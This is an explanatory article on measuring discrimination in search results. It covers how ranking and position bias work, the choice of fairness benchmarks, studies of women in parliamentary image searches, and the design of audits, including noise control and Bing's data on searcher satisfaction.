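# Measuring discrimination in search results: audit methods, findings and fair ranking

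## How a results page is built and who it can disadvantage

Search engines, job boards, shopping sites and professional networks answer queries by choosing a few items from a very large collection and ranking them. The choice and the ranking affect which businesses find customers, which job candidates hear from recruiters, and what people come to believe about groups they look up. Researchers who study discrimination in search ask whether these systems treat people unequally according to gender, race, age, religion, nationality or another demographic trait, by how much, and why. They mainly use audits, which are studies that send planned queries to a working system, or examine its logs, to measure how it behaves.

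An audit can cover the whole results page, which is everything a search system returns for one query, including links, images, advertisements, suggestions and any AI-written answer. A different process produces each part, and a group can be disadvantaged in one part but treated well in another.

### From query to page

When someone starts typing a search for a divorce lawyer, the search box suggests completions based largely on what other people have searched for. If she picks one, she may run a different query from the one she had in mind, and every later stage works on that query.

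The engine then looks for candidates in an index, a stored catalogue of pages that its crawlers (programs that follow links and copy what they find) have already visited. A page missing from the index cannot appear, however good it is. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022), a survey of fairness research on search and recommendation, cites work from the 2000s that found search engines under-indexed Chinese web pages. To search the index, older methods match words and give rare words more weight. Newer methods place queries and documents in a shared numerical space where texts with similar meanings lie close together, so a search for "divorce" can find a page about "dissolution of marriage" that never uses the word "divorce".

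Classifiers are programs that sort items into categories. Some remove spam or, when a filter is on, sexual material from the candidates, while others add labels such as genre or intended audience. Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss because the item disappears. If a filter misclassified a law firm's page of legal advice for gay couples as pornography, the firm would lose its place in the results before ranking began. Similarly, parents who browse the children's section will not find a children's book that the system failed to label as one.

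The system gives each remaining result a relevance score, which estimates how well it serves the query, and usually sorts the results from highest score to lowest. In most current systems, the estimate comes from a machine-learning model trained on records of what earlier searchers clicked, bought or rated. The score can depend on who is searching, since a programmer and a herpetologist who both type "python" probably want different pages. It can also depend on the results already on the list. Some systems push a result down when it closely resembles the one above it, so a second lawyer whose practice is similar to the first's may lose second place to a different kind of page.

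Platforms select advertisements separately from other search results, through an auction in which advertisers bid on keywords. The platform usually weighs each bid together with a forecast of how many people will click. An advertiser may also supply several versions of the text and let the platform pick the one that draws the most clicks. Users' clicks can therefore affect both an advertisement's wording and its position. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) gives this as one possible explanation for Latanya Sweeney's finding that searches for Black-sounding names brought up more advertisements suggesting an arrest record.

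The newest part of the page is the AI-written answer, which a large language model composes in reply to a search. Google introduced its version, AI Overviews, in 2024. The US District Court for the District of Columbia described how it works in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), its ruling on remedies in the antitrust case over Google's search monopoly. Google runs the ordinary search first, then the model summarizes the results, and the summary goes at the top of the page. So the answer also lacks whatever the earlier stages left out, and the model's training may add a slant of its own. Google does not show an overview for every query, though one of its executives testified that she expected the share of queries with one to keep rising.

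The US District Court for the District of Columbia cited some evidence that features like AI Overviews reduce clicks on ordinary links. It also cited a trial exhibit according to which a page linked in an overview gets more clicks than it would have had as an ordinary listing for the same query. If both are true, a lawyer whose site competes on this page gains a lot from being among the summary's few linked sources, and a good position in the list below is worth less than it was.

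### Position bias and the click loop

Position bias is the tendency of searchers to look at and click higher results more than lower ones. To account for it, one common model for evaluating search systems assumes that searchers start at the top and that their chance of reaching a result falls by the same proportion with each position down the page. A result's exposure is the attention its position is likely to bring it. Exposure at the top is scarce because only one result can come first, so two lawyers with almost equal scores can receive very different amounts of it.

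Clicks then feed back into the ranking. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, a trade-press digest of the same antitrust ruling, lists some of what Google records: which link a user clicks, how long they hover over it, and whether and how quickly they return to the results. Google trains Navboost, one of its ranking systems, on 13 months of such data.

Suppose two lawyers are equally good, but searchers click the first result twice as often as the second. After 300 clicks, the lawyer listed first has 200 and the other has 100. A system that treated each click as a vote for quality would rate the first lawyer twice as highly and keep her on top, where she would continue to get more clicks. Her clicks would count as evidence of relevance even if she was originally ranked first by chance. If she was ranked first for a reason related to a demographic trait, this loop would preserve the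 advantage without anyone intending it.

Engineers can correct for this problem by discounting clicks according to position, or by occasionally shuffling the order to see how lower results do when placed higher. Outsiders can't easily tell how well such corrections work inside a particular commercial engine. The same lawyers also appear in many searches, and their order can change from one search to the next, so researchers often judge treatment over many searches instead of on one page.

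### Who can lose

Ekstrand and colleagues separate the people whom results show or describe, the people who supply results, and the people who search.

The people a results page shows or describes may not take part in the search or even know about it. Image searches for "CEO" have tended to over-represent white men. Women and people of other races lose nothing material when someone opens such a page, but the searcher gets a false impression of who holds the job, and perhaps of who could. The harm can also extend well beyond the people pictured. One search engine displayed a row of photographs headed "Famous Cherokee Indians", and most of the celebrities in it had no documented Cherokee ancestry or affiliation. The celebrities probably suffered little, but the page harmed Cherokee people, who hardly appeared on it, by misinforming searchers about what it means to be Cherokee.

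The people who supply results include the lawyers with their websites, as well as musicians, sellers and authors. They want exposure because it brings income and reputation, but they have little control over it because they have to wait for a suitable searcher to arrive. A job candidate in a recruiter's search both supplies her profile and is the person it describes. She can miss out on an interview because of a low rank, and if many candidates like her are ranked low, recruiters may come to think that such candidates are rare. When she uses the same platform to look for vacancies, she is the searcher and employers supply the results.

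A search system can disadvantage some users by giving them worse results than others. A company that tunes its system for average satisfaction may serve its largest group of users well and a smaller one badly. In simulations that Ekstrand and colleagues cite, poorly served users gradually left, and such departures can raise the measured average. A system can also disadvantage users by showing them different content. A property site that showed minority buyers a narrower set of neighbourhoods would repeat the steering by estate agents that helped bring about the US Fair Housing Act. Click records might not reveal this steering, because people can click only on the results they are shown.

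A remedy that suits one of these parties may not suit another. Evening out exposure over a hundred searches may be enough for suppliers. But alternating between a varied set of pictures and a uniform one may still disadvantage the people portrayed, because each searcher may see only one set.

### Disparity, discrimination and harm

A disparity is a measured difference between groups, whatever its cause. Discrimination is a disparity that comes from group membership, or from a practice that disadvantages a group without adequate justification. An image search for past US presidents returns only men, the largest possible gender disparity, but the results accurately reflect who has held the office. Ekstrand and colleagues similarly distinguish bias, a system's factual departure from some target, from fairness, a moral or legal judgement about it. Measurements can establish bias, but a judgement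 about fairness also needs an argument about what would justify the difference.

Direct discrimination bases a decision on the trait itself, as when a recruiting system lowers a candidate's score because her profile identifies her as a woman. Indirect discrimination results from a rule that looks neutral. Suppose the system ranked candidates by years of unbroken employment. It would not use gender, but it would rank many women lower because they had taken time off to raise children. If unbroken employment predicted little about job performance, the rule would be hard to defend. American lawyers call the direct form disparate treatment and the indirect form disparate impact. A plaintiff can bring a disparate-impact claim without showing intent, but proving an unequal effect is not enough to win, because the burden of justification then moves between the two sides.

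Checking one trait at a time can miss both forms. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw pointed out in 1989 that an employer might promote Black men and white women but pass over Black women, who then had trouble proving discrimination by race or gender alone. She called harm that arises from a combination of traits "intersectionality", and the concept applies directly to queries that name two traits.

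Harms also differ in kind. A qualified candidate on the fourth page of a recruiter's search loses an opportunity to another candidate. A search that lists a non-binary author as a man misrepresents that author, which is a harm even if the book sells just as well. The wrong label may also keep the book out of searches where readers would have found it, so one error can cause both kinds of harm. Lost opportunities are usually easier to count because a scarce good is being divided, and much of the research on fair search has concentrated on them.

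### The origins of the field

In *Shaping the web*, first published in 2000, Introna and Nissenbaum (2007) argued that search engines raise political as well as technical issues. They wrote that engines systematically exclude some sites and some types of sites in favour of others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. By one estimate, reported in *Searching Web Equality*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the article, the web then held some 800 million pages, and even the leading engines indexed only a fraction of them. The article's argument was about suppliers, specifically which sites searchers could find at all and which ones got the few places at the top. A later retrospective, *The Politics of Search* (2010), credits the article with introducing scholars to the subject.

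Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) drew attention to the people whom search results describe. In 2009, a colleague suggested that Noble search Google for "black girls", and the results stunned her. She tried again in 2011, looking for things to do with her stepdaughter and the girl's cousins, and got a page full of pornography, although the query contained no sexual word. She had expected her history of reading Black feminist work on that computer to change the results, but it had not. She saved the first page on September 18, 2011, and classed half of its ten results as sexualized. Three were blogs on the social or cultural life of Black women and girls, and one belonged to a British band of white men. The advertisements beside the results were also sexual. In an extract published by TIME, she notes that Google did not block explicit content from its advertising programme until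 2014.

Noble argues that popularity, the obvious explanation, does not excuse anyone. A 2013 United Nations campaign displayed real Google suggestions for completing "women should", including "stay at home" and "be slaves", as evidence of what the public thinks. She objected that the campaign treated search as a reflection of its users and ignored the engine's design. Ranking by popularity is a choice, and it lets the majority determine what people see about a minority. Even if every Black girl searched for herself, people looking for pornography would still outnumber them. Advertising money also influences what appears on the page. Much of Noble's case can stand even if nobody at Google wanted this result, since indirect discrimination does not require intent.

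Noble's searches establish that the page existed and was not a passing accident, but they can't establish much more. She expected her chapter, which covers 2009 to 2015, to be history by the time people read it. She kept searching at least once a month, and by her account in TIME the results changed about five months after she published a magazine article on the subject in 2012, though she does not claim to have caused the change. A saved page records what one person received on one day, but doesn't show how many others received the same results. It also doesn't show how much of the problem was due to race and how much to gender, because her 2013 searches for Asian, Latina and white girls returned commercialized or sexualized results as well. Past clicks, paid optimization by pornographic sites, a shortage of other pages using the phrase, or the ranking rule itself could each have produced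 the same ten links, so the page doesn't identify the cause. People also tend to save and share pages that shock them, so a collection of such pages is weak evidence of how common they are.

Metaxa and colleagues describe this kind of discrimination as "apparent only in aggregate". Their solution, which Sweeney had used for advertisements, is to send the system a wide range of planned inputs and compare the results statistically.

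## Choosing the yardstick: equal shares, real-world shares or relevance

An audit might find that 42% of the people pictured in search results for "lawyer" are women. To judge whether that is too few, the auditor needs a yardstick, meaning the group share or treatment to compare the results with. Suppose women make up 51% of the country's adults, 40% of its practising lawyers and 55% of its newly qualified lawyers. The pictures then under-represent women by 9 percentage points compared with the adult population, over-represent them by 2 points compared with practising lawyers, and under-represent them by 13 points compared with newly qualified lawyers.

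*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of fairness research on AI image generators, found that papers largely don't justify their choice of targets such as an even gender split. According to the survey, matching real-world statistics is also a value claim, and authors should explain why they chose a target and what they give up for it. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), also on image generators, partly does this by stating its target as an explicit distribution and measuring how far the output is from it. Readers can then redo the comparison with a target they prefer, although someone still has to choose which target to use.

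### Shares of what?

The simplest yardstick is an equal share for every group. *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?* (2019), a study of how digital platforms depict four professions, calls this demographic parity and uses it alongside labour statistics. Demographic parity requires no outside data, but anyone who applies it must assume that the groups' actual numbers are equal or should not matter.

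A population benchmark compares each group's share of the results with its share of the population. The reasoning is that every group would fill every role in proportion to its size if nothing held it back, or at least that the page should look like society. This reasoning is strongest for institutions that are supposed to represent everyone. In *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026) audited image searches for parliaments and used 50% as one benchmark because women are about half of the population. They argue that pages below 50% help to present politics as a male sphere, with women as a minority. Equal shares and population shares are nearly the same for gender but can differ widely for race. About 41% of US residents are non-white, and an even split among several racial groups would give the smallest ones far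 more than their share of the population.

An auditor can instead compare the results page with the people who hold the job or sit in the institution. This comparison treats the page as a description of today's workforce and accepts that workforce as given, however it came about. Rohrbach and colleagues call it a "much stricter measure of gender bias" because it counts only what the search engine adds to an existing inequality.

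Eligible candidates are a different group from current office-holders, and often a more diverse one. Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2025), in *Campaigning through the lens of Google*, searched for the names of all 5,883 candidates in the 2023 Swiss federal elections. Women made up 42.5% of the official lists, but 38.7% of the people pictured in one round of searches and 39.1% in the other. Their share of the people pictured was about 11 points below an even split, but less than 4 points below their share of the lists. Using the lists as the yardstick assumes that the nomination process was fair, or at least that the search engine should not be held responsible for it. This comparison would not reveal that a party rarely nominates women.

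For a search engine, the pool can also be its own stock of documents. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) credits Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi with an early version of this idea from 2002, in which a fair search neither exaggerates nor marginalizes any set of items in the database. The auditor must still decide which collection to use. *Towards More Accountable Search Engines* (2021) compared the people Google featured for various professions with two pools, the full search results and a knowledge base, and found more gender bias in the comparison with the knowledge base. An audit that uses only the full results will miss any skew that the featured people share with them.

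### Relevance and matched cases

A group's share of the results does not show where its members rank, which matters a great deal when the results are people or businesses competing for attention. Many fair-ranking researchers therefore want exposure to be proportional to relevance, so that a slightly less relevant lawyer gets only slightly less attention. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) lists meaning, relevance, quality, usability and context among the signals that order its results. Sorting by such signals does not make exposure proportional to relevance, because of position bias, the tendency of users to focus on the top results.

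In *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023) question whether relevance is a suitable basis for allocating exposure. Engineers developed relevance scores to predict what helps the searcher, and fairness researchers later used them to measure what a result deserves. The two can differ in hiring, for example, where recruiters gain from seeing qualified people who will stay, while job seekers gain from being seen by employers who are likely to hire them. They set five conditions that a relevance score should meet before anyone uses it to allocate exposure: credibility, consistency, stability, comparability and availability.

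Balagopalan and colleagues then simulated a system that infers relevance from clicks, and it failed on availability and comparability. Because lower results get few clicks, such a system cannot reliably estimate how much more relevant one group is than another.

Equal treatment of matched cases sets no target share; it requires a system to treat two candidates alike if they differ only in their group. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), a benchmark for language models, applies this rule to recommendations but not to descriptions. A model may report documented disparities when someone asks about likely real-world outcomes, but group membership alone should not decide its choice between otherwise identical candidates. One of the benchmark's scores is how much more often a model treats groups as equal when recommending than when describing. A model that always or never answers "equal"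 would score badly.

This yardstick is close to the legal idea of direct discrimination, and few people would reject it. But it can miss indirect discrimination. For example, if a system rewards unbroken employment, comparing men and women with equally unbroken careers will show no disparity.

### Trusting the record or assuming equality

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, treat questions like whether a career record is a fair measure of a candidate as central to the subject. They distinguish between the qualities a decision-maker would like to judge, the measurements available, and the decisions that follow. A college may want students with perseverance, for example, but have only survey answers and exam marks. Nobody can observe the qualities directly, so every method for making decisions fair needs an assumption about them.

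One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measured difference between any two people is close to the true difference. If this holds, a college can be fair by treating applicants with similar records similarly.

The other is "we're all equal", the assumption that underlying qualities are distributed almost identically in every group, although individuals differ. A gap between groups in the records then points to faulty measurement. Friedler and colleagues cite research in which verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, functioned differently for African-American test-takers. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) considers two groups that reoffend equally often, where police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime. A model trained on arrest records would probably rate that group as more dangerous.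 When the assumption holds, giving groups similar overall outcomes guarantees non-discrimination in the paper's sense.

People can adopt this second assumption without believing that groups perform equally today. They may think the differences come from circumstances people can't control, such as a poor neighbourhood school, and that the decision should disregard them. The mathematics is the same either way. Better data won't settle the dispute in that case, because it is about what people should be held responsible for.

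A wrong assumption does harm in either direction. If a college equalizes outcomes between groups that really differ in the relevant ability, some stronger applicants will lose out to weaker ones from the other group. If it trusts skewed records, its decisions will be skewed too.

The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) classifies ranking methods by the same two assumptions. Exposure in proportion to relevance requires trust in the relevance score, while equal exposure for each group fits the assumption of underlying equality. Using the pool of candidates as the yardstick combines the two, since it treats groups as equally good once they are in the pool but relies on the process that let them in. The scheme fits image search less well, because the results for a parliament aren't a judgement of who deserves a seat. The choice of yardstick there depends more on what the page is for.

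### Women in 56 parliaments

The parliamentary audits show how much depends on that choice. In the first week of August 2023, Rohrbach and colleagues ran Google image searches for 84 legislative chambers in 56 countries, using a local internet address for each country. Each query combined the chamber's name with the word for "person" in the country's dominant language, as in "senate person". Adding "person" brought up people instead of buildings and avoided terms like "politician", which have a grammatical gender in many languages. The team collected the first 75 images for each query and used commercial software to label the gender of the 58,343 people in them.

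Women made up 29.2% of the people in Google's pictures for lower or single chambers and 28.1% for upper chambers. The pictures under-represent women by more than 20 points compared with an even split, but slightly over-represent them compared with their average share of seats in the world's parliaments, which is 26.7%.

The global average is a crude comparison because someone who searches for a chamber sees pictures of only that chamber. The pictures under-represented women relative to a chamber's actual membership in 20 cases, over-represented them in 21, and showed no statistically clear difference in 43. The results for the US House of Representatives matched its membership, while those for the Senate fell 5.8 points short, though with a margin of error that almost reached zero. The average is therefore accurate partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out, which doesn't help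 women in the 20 chambers where they were under-represented.

Because search results also vary at random, the team repeated the study in March 2024 to check whether the pattern held. In each of 11 locations, 20 simulated users ran each query at the same moment. The queries covered 20 chambers in 11 countries, and the 4,400 searches returned 152,098 images. Women made up 22.5% of the people pictured for lower chambers and 27.0% for upper chambers. The replication covered far fewer countries than the 2023 study, so the lower-chamber figure isn't evidence of a decline.

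Chambers with more women again tended to have more women in their image results, but the relationship was loose. In the main model, each additional percentage point of women among the members was associated with only half a point more in the images. If that holds generally, image results make parliaments look more alike in their share of women than they are. A simple correlation across the chambers was positive but not statistically significant, perhaps because there were only 20.

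### What skewed pages do to viewers

Rohrbach and colleagues also ran two experiments to test whether such pages change people's beliefs. In one, 304 Americans and 303 Britons estimated the share of women in their own lower chamber, looked at a mock page of Google image results for at least 20 seconds, and estimated again. Some saw a page with equal numbers of women and men, and others saw one with nine men for every woman. Compared with the balanced page, the skewed page lowered estimates by about 11 percentage points in the American sample and 12 in the British one. People who had seen the skewed page were about 11 points below the true figure, while those who had seen the balanced page were almost exactly right on average.

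The other experiment, with 781 Americans, varied race as well as gender and dropped the initial estimate, in case people anchored on it. A page with few women lowered estimates of women's share of the House by 11.5 points, and a page with few non-white politicians lowered estimates of their share by 10.6.

In both experiments, the lower estimates went along with a belief that candidates from the group were less electable and a weaker sense that government listens. These indirect effects were small, with an effect on women's perceived electability of 0.17 points on a scale from −5 to +5 in the first experiment. The indirect effects are also less certain than the effect on the estimates, because the researchers randomly assigned the pages but could not randomly assign people's beliefs about parliament.

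Women made up 10% of the people on the experiments' skewed page, far below the averages of 22.5% to 29.2% in the audits. The experiments therefore show that an extreme page can mislead people immediately after they see it, but not that Google's actual results do so or how long an effect would last. No participant saw a page that matched the real membership, so the experiments also can't show whether an accurate page would leave viewers better or worse informed than a balanced one.

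### Mirror or correct?

Google defends its results by saying that they mirror the web. After complaints about image searches that named racial and ethnic groups, the company wrote on September 5, 2025 that search engines "reflect how things on the web are labeled", according to PPC Land's *Google admits search engine algorithm challenges amid bias controversy*. In a submission to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, Google described Search as an index of the open web and said that users expect its results to reflect every relevant page. Google also says on its website that objectionable content in the results does not represent its opinions, and that it limits removals to keep access to information open.

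Search results that reflect the web accurately can still misrepresent the world. Men, for example, may make up a larger share of the lawyers pictured online than of the profession. There is a good argument for showing real-world shares instead. Someone who looks up a parliament with few women should be able to learn that it has few women, and a page with equal numbers of women and men could hide the inequality that reformers want people to notice. Correcting results also requires someone to decide which groups and queries qualify. Rohrbach and colleagues favour addressing under-representation, yet they concede that equal representation is hard to apply across gender, race, ethnicity and religion at once, and that imposing it everywhere could create new problems.

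The best reply is that accurate results can still do harm. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) notes that women were 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and discusses whether image results for "CEO" should reflect that number. It argues that the people affected should be among those who help judge the harm, even if their judgement conflicts with perfectly accurate data. A girl who sees 19 men and one woman gets an accurate picture of the present, but may conclude that her own chances of becoming a chief executive are poor. The paper adds that Google had recently increased the proportion of women in its results for "CEO". Google also says that it raises high-quality information in its rankings, so it already does more than reflect what it finds.

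Defenders of mirroring can reply that ranking for quality serves the searcher's purpose, whereas adjusting the share of women serves someone else's, usually without the searcher's knowledge. That seems right for a query about who sits in the Senate, which has a factual answer. It is less convincing for "CEO", because a person who needs a photograph for a slide is not trying to find out how many CEOs are women and loses little if half of the pictures show women. In the experiments, people who saw balanced pages also gave estimates close to the truth or slightly above it, so the risk of misleading them may be small, at least after one short look.

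Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, challenge the reliance on descriptive accuracy. They propose judging depictions by the political theorist Nancy Fraser's standard of justice, which requires that people can take part in social life as peers. They write about generative AI, but their argument also applies to the page of search results that Noble saved in 2011. Counting who appeared on that page would have missed most of the problem, which was how the results portrayed Black girls.

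## Collecting results: audit designs and control of noise

After choosing a benchmark, an auditor needs to collect search results to compare with it. Results vary between places, accounts and days, so two people may see different pages for reasons unrelated to who they are.

The method for auditing search comes from studies of housing and employment. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed field experiments to detect racial discrimination in housing. Researchers who study hiring send employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha, a swap test in which only the name signals the applicant's group. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed similar tests for online platforms in *Auditing Algorithms*, a conference paper that has the same title as the later survey by Metaxa and colleagues. They pointed out that a housing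 audit estimates how common discrimination is among many landlords, while a search audit usually targets one company, which has the means and motive to resist.

### Who runs the searches

The most direct approach is to read the system's code. American Airlines once ran a booking system, SABRE, that often listed the airline's own flights above shorter and cheaper ones. In 1984 US regulators required such systems to disclose their sorting criteria to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would work for modern platforms, because publishing the code would help spammers, and because even experts often can't tell from code alone what a system will do, since its behaviour also depends on the data it processes. In *WEIRD Audits?*, Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024) reviewed 176 audits of online platforms published up to the end of 2024 and found only one that examined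 code, a study of open-source news apps.

Half of the audits in the review (87) used plain scraping, in which a script sends queries and saves the pages without imitating any particular kind of user. The auditor controls the wording, timing and location of every search and can run many searches. But the script doesn't show what real searchers see, because they have accounts and histories. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), a study based on 1.4 million different Google queries, describes the search results it collected as only what someone might have seen at the time.

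Another 48 audits imitated users with specific characteristics, often through scripted accounts known as sock puppets. The auditor can give two accounts different ages or browsing habits and keep everything else the same, so a consistent difference in results must come from the trait that varies. *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), an audit of Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, added location, browser language and browsing history to its bots in stages to see how each affected the results. Scripted accounts can also imitate traits that volunteers may not want to discuss, such as poverty or HIV status. However, an invented history may be too short or crude to affect results as a real one would.

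An auditor can instead pay people, or ask volunteers, to run set searches from their own accounts. Sandvig and colleagues considered this the most promising of their designs, partly because a person using a website by hand is less likely to break its rules than a script is. The auditor still controls the queries, but no longer knows every way the participants differ. In *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018) dealt with part of this problem by collecting each page twice from the same person, once in a standard browser window and once in incognito mode. Participants who were logged in to Google saw larger differences between the two versions.

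People can also donate records of their ordinary searches, usually through a browser extension. *Market or Markets?* (2024), a study of Google's market share, collected its data this way. Donated records show what people actually searched for and received, which scripted searches can't show. But the auditor doesn't control the searches, so worse results for one group could be due to its queries, its location or the engine. The sample must also include enough people from each group, and those with the most sensitive searches are probably the least willing to share them.

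A search company's own logs record the results shown to millions of users and what those users did next. Normally only the company can use the logs, and it decides what to publish. The review found three studies that platforms had run on themselves, at Alibaba, Twitter and LinkedIn.

### Separating a real difference from noise

To test whether Google gives women and men different results, an auditor could create one account for each gender, run the same searches from both and compare the pages. The pages would probably differ even if Google ignored gender. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2013) identifies several reasons. Google updates its index constantly, its data centres hold slightly different copies, it runs experiments that change the results for some users, and it adapts results to the searcher's location.

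One search can also affect the next. When the team searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, some results for the second search were about Urban Outfitters in Hawaii. In a test with another pair of queries, this carry-over disappeared after about 10 minutes.

To remove these influences, the team sent each query from all accounts at the same time, through neighbouring internet addresses and to a single Google address, then waited 11 minutes before the next one. They used the normal search page because Google's interface for programmers can return different results. They repeated the searches daily for a week. *Googling the Big Lie* (2024), an audit of results about the 2020 US election, cleared stored browser data between searches to prevent carry-over and ran 40 identical agents per search engine in each location so that one unusual results page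 would have little influence.

Auditors who hold location constant also need to check that the search engine places each machine where they intended. Hannak and colleagues rented 22 machines in an Amazon data centre in Virginia, but nine of them received results meant for the United Kingdom, probably because a database listed the wrong location for their IP addresses. An auditor who had assigned the "female" account to one of those nine would have found a large but spurious gender effect.

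Some noise remains after all this, and the team measured it with duplicate accounts. Their gender experiment had four accounts, labelled male, female, other and female again. The two female accounts were identical, so any difference between their results had to be noise. Only a difference between the male and female accounts that exceeded this noise floor would count as personalization, meaning results adapted to the user. The calculation is a subtraction:

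personalization = (share of results that differ between user and control) − (share that differ between two identical controls)

If a man's results page differed from a control's in 20% of positions, but the pages of two identical controls differed in 15%, gender could account for at most 5 percentage points.

The team applied this method to 200 paid American participants, who each ran 80 searches through the researchers' server while two fresh accounts ran the same searches in parallel. On average, 11.7% of results differed because of personalization, with fewer differences at the top of the page than further down. This figure was a lower bound because the set-up required an unencrypted version of Google that switched off some personalization. Many of the differences were in local information, such as the addresses of nearby shops.

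The team then used scripted accounts to look for causes. Being logged in changed the order of results, and location changed both the order and which results appeared. Declared gender and age had no measurable effect, and neither did a week of searching, clicking or browsing meant to imitate users of a particular age, income, education or ethnic group.

These experiments took place in autumn 2012, and Google has changed a lot since. Even for 2012, they can't rule out an effect that takes months of history to develop, or one confined to a few queries that an average over 120 queries would hide. Location also matters for discrimination, because in a segregated city it can stand in for race or income.

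Timing affected results at least as much as any trait the team tested. The team measured reordering by counting the insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps needed to turn one list of results into another. Results for accounts in different states differed by about two such changes on the same day, while results for a single account differed by about three from one day to the next. A study that sampled California on Monday and Massachusetts on Tuesday would therefore have mostly measured change over time. AI-written answers add another source of variation because a model can word its reply differently each time.

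### Which queries, and whose

Careful controls do not correct for a poor choice of queries. An auditor who tries many searches and reports only the striking results will find some by chance alone. If an engine treated women and men identically across 200 occupations, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag about ten of them.

Search results also depend on how a query is worded, and people who already believe a claim may word it differently from people who are merely curious. *SWARM* (2026), a dataset for detecting Russian propaganda in search results, therefore pairs a propaganda-framed query with a neutral one for each narrative. An audit of gender or race discrimination could likewise pair hostile and neutral queries and report the results for each separately.

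The usual remedy is to define a population of queries and sample from it. Hannak and colleagues took 110 of their 120 queries from Google's published list of popular searches for 2011, and the other ten from the health site WebMD. Popular queries affect many people, but their results are a poor guide to those for rare queries, where an engine has fewer clicks to learn from. Large samples can be unrepresentative too. The 1.4 million queries in the study of warning banners were "search directives", which people urge others to look up, and may differ greatly from everyday searches. Outsiders rarely know how often people use a query, so they can't easily weight a sample to match real use.

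Auditors have much freedom in all these choices. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), an audit of AI restaurant recommendations, cites criticism that such studies rest on arbitrary design decisions that researchers seldom disclose or justify. In response, it registered its hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data. Registration prevents auditors from quietly dropping queries that show nothing, but it can't make a badly chosen list representative.

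Audit research as a whole has also sampled narrowly. Of the 176 audits that Urman and colleagues reviewed, 67 examined Google Search. The United States was included in 100 audits, followed by Germany with 24. English featured in 132 audits and Mandarin Chinese in five, while none focused on Hindi, which has about 609 million speakers. Of the 46 audits that considered demographic groups, 38 covered gender, and 32 of those treated it as binary. Race and age each appeared in 17 audits, nationality in four and religion in three.

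An engine can use the same ranking rules everywhere and still produce different disparities, because the available pages differ by language. Findings about English results in the United States may therefore not hold elsewhere. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) attributes the narrow focus of audits partly to differences among researchers, since those with less prestigious employers or less secure status find it harder to get data and riskier to antagonize a platform. One exception is *SWARM*, which drew on searches in nine languages, including Hindi, sent from six countries to four engines in January 2024.

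### Does the engine serve every searcher equally well?

The audits above compare pages, but comparing pages cannot show whether identical results suit one person much better than another. Mehrotra, Anderson and colleagues investigated this in *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (2017), using internal logs from Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

The team took two weeks of data from February 2016 for a random subset of desktop and laptop users in the English-speaking US market. Users had stated their age and gender when they registered. The team also predicted both traits from each person's search history and dropped anyone whose prediction didn't match. That left 4 million users and 32 million page views. Fewer than 1% of the users were under 18 and only 13% were 18 to 34, while 41% were 35 to 54 and 45% were 55 to 74.

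Bing could not ask all these people whether they were satisfied, so the team used four indirect measures:

- graded utility, a model's estimate of satisfaction from the outcome of the search and the effort involved
- the reformulation rate, or how often people reworded a query and tried again
- the number of clicks on the page
- the number of successful clicks, which kept someone on the linked page for more than 30 seconds

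Older users did better on all four, and by a wide margin. Women and men scored about the same.

The age gap may have causes other than Bing serving younger users worse. About 30% of older users made navigational queries, which look for a particular website and are easy to answer, compared with 13% of younger users. Younger people also made more rare queries. If older people read more slowly, they may spend 30 seconds on a useless page before giving up, which the log will record as a success. An average over all users would also mislead, because if people over 50 make a tenth of all searches, bad results about late-career retirement planning will barely affect it.

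The team's context-matching method compared searches that were as similar as possible. It kept only navigational queries that every group had made at least ten times. Within those, it kept only cases where the first eight results were the same and the user ended on the result that most people chose. This reduced the data to 1.2 million page views. The age differences shrank greatly, and there was still no visible gap between women and men.

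Mehrotra and colleagues took this as a sign that the raw age gap did not reflect real differences in satisfaction. But the matching is so strict that it removes much of what an auditor would want to find. It keeps only searches that ended in apparent success and where everyone saw the same page. If Bing often failed younger users on difficult questions, or gave them worse pages, the comparison would have excluded those searches.

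A multilevel model, fitted to 1.4 million page views, covered a much wider range of queries. Its basic equation was

E[Y] = f⁻¹(α + βX)

Here Y is one of the four measures, X is the difficulty of the query, and f is a function that fits the equation to the scale of the measure. The starting level α and the slope β could differ for every combination of age, gender and topic, so the model could compare an older and a younger person who entered equally hard queries on the same topic. Older users again did slightly better, and for successful clicks the gap was wider on the hardest queries. Gender made little difference. The model did not control for what people wanted from their searches, which may differ by age even when they type the same words.

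The team's third method estimated the difference in satisfaction between groups directly, without estimating absolute levels. It used 2.7 billion pairs of page views, each pair for the same query but from users in different groups, and tried to identify the more satisfied user in each pair. If only one user had reworded the query, the method counted the other as more satisfied. Otherwise, it chose a user only when the gap in graded utility or successful clicks was well above what the multilevel model suggested demographic habits could produce. It left the remaining pairs undecided.

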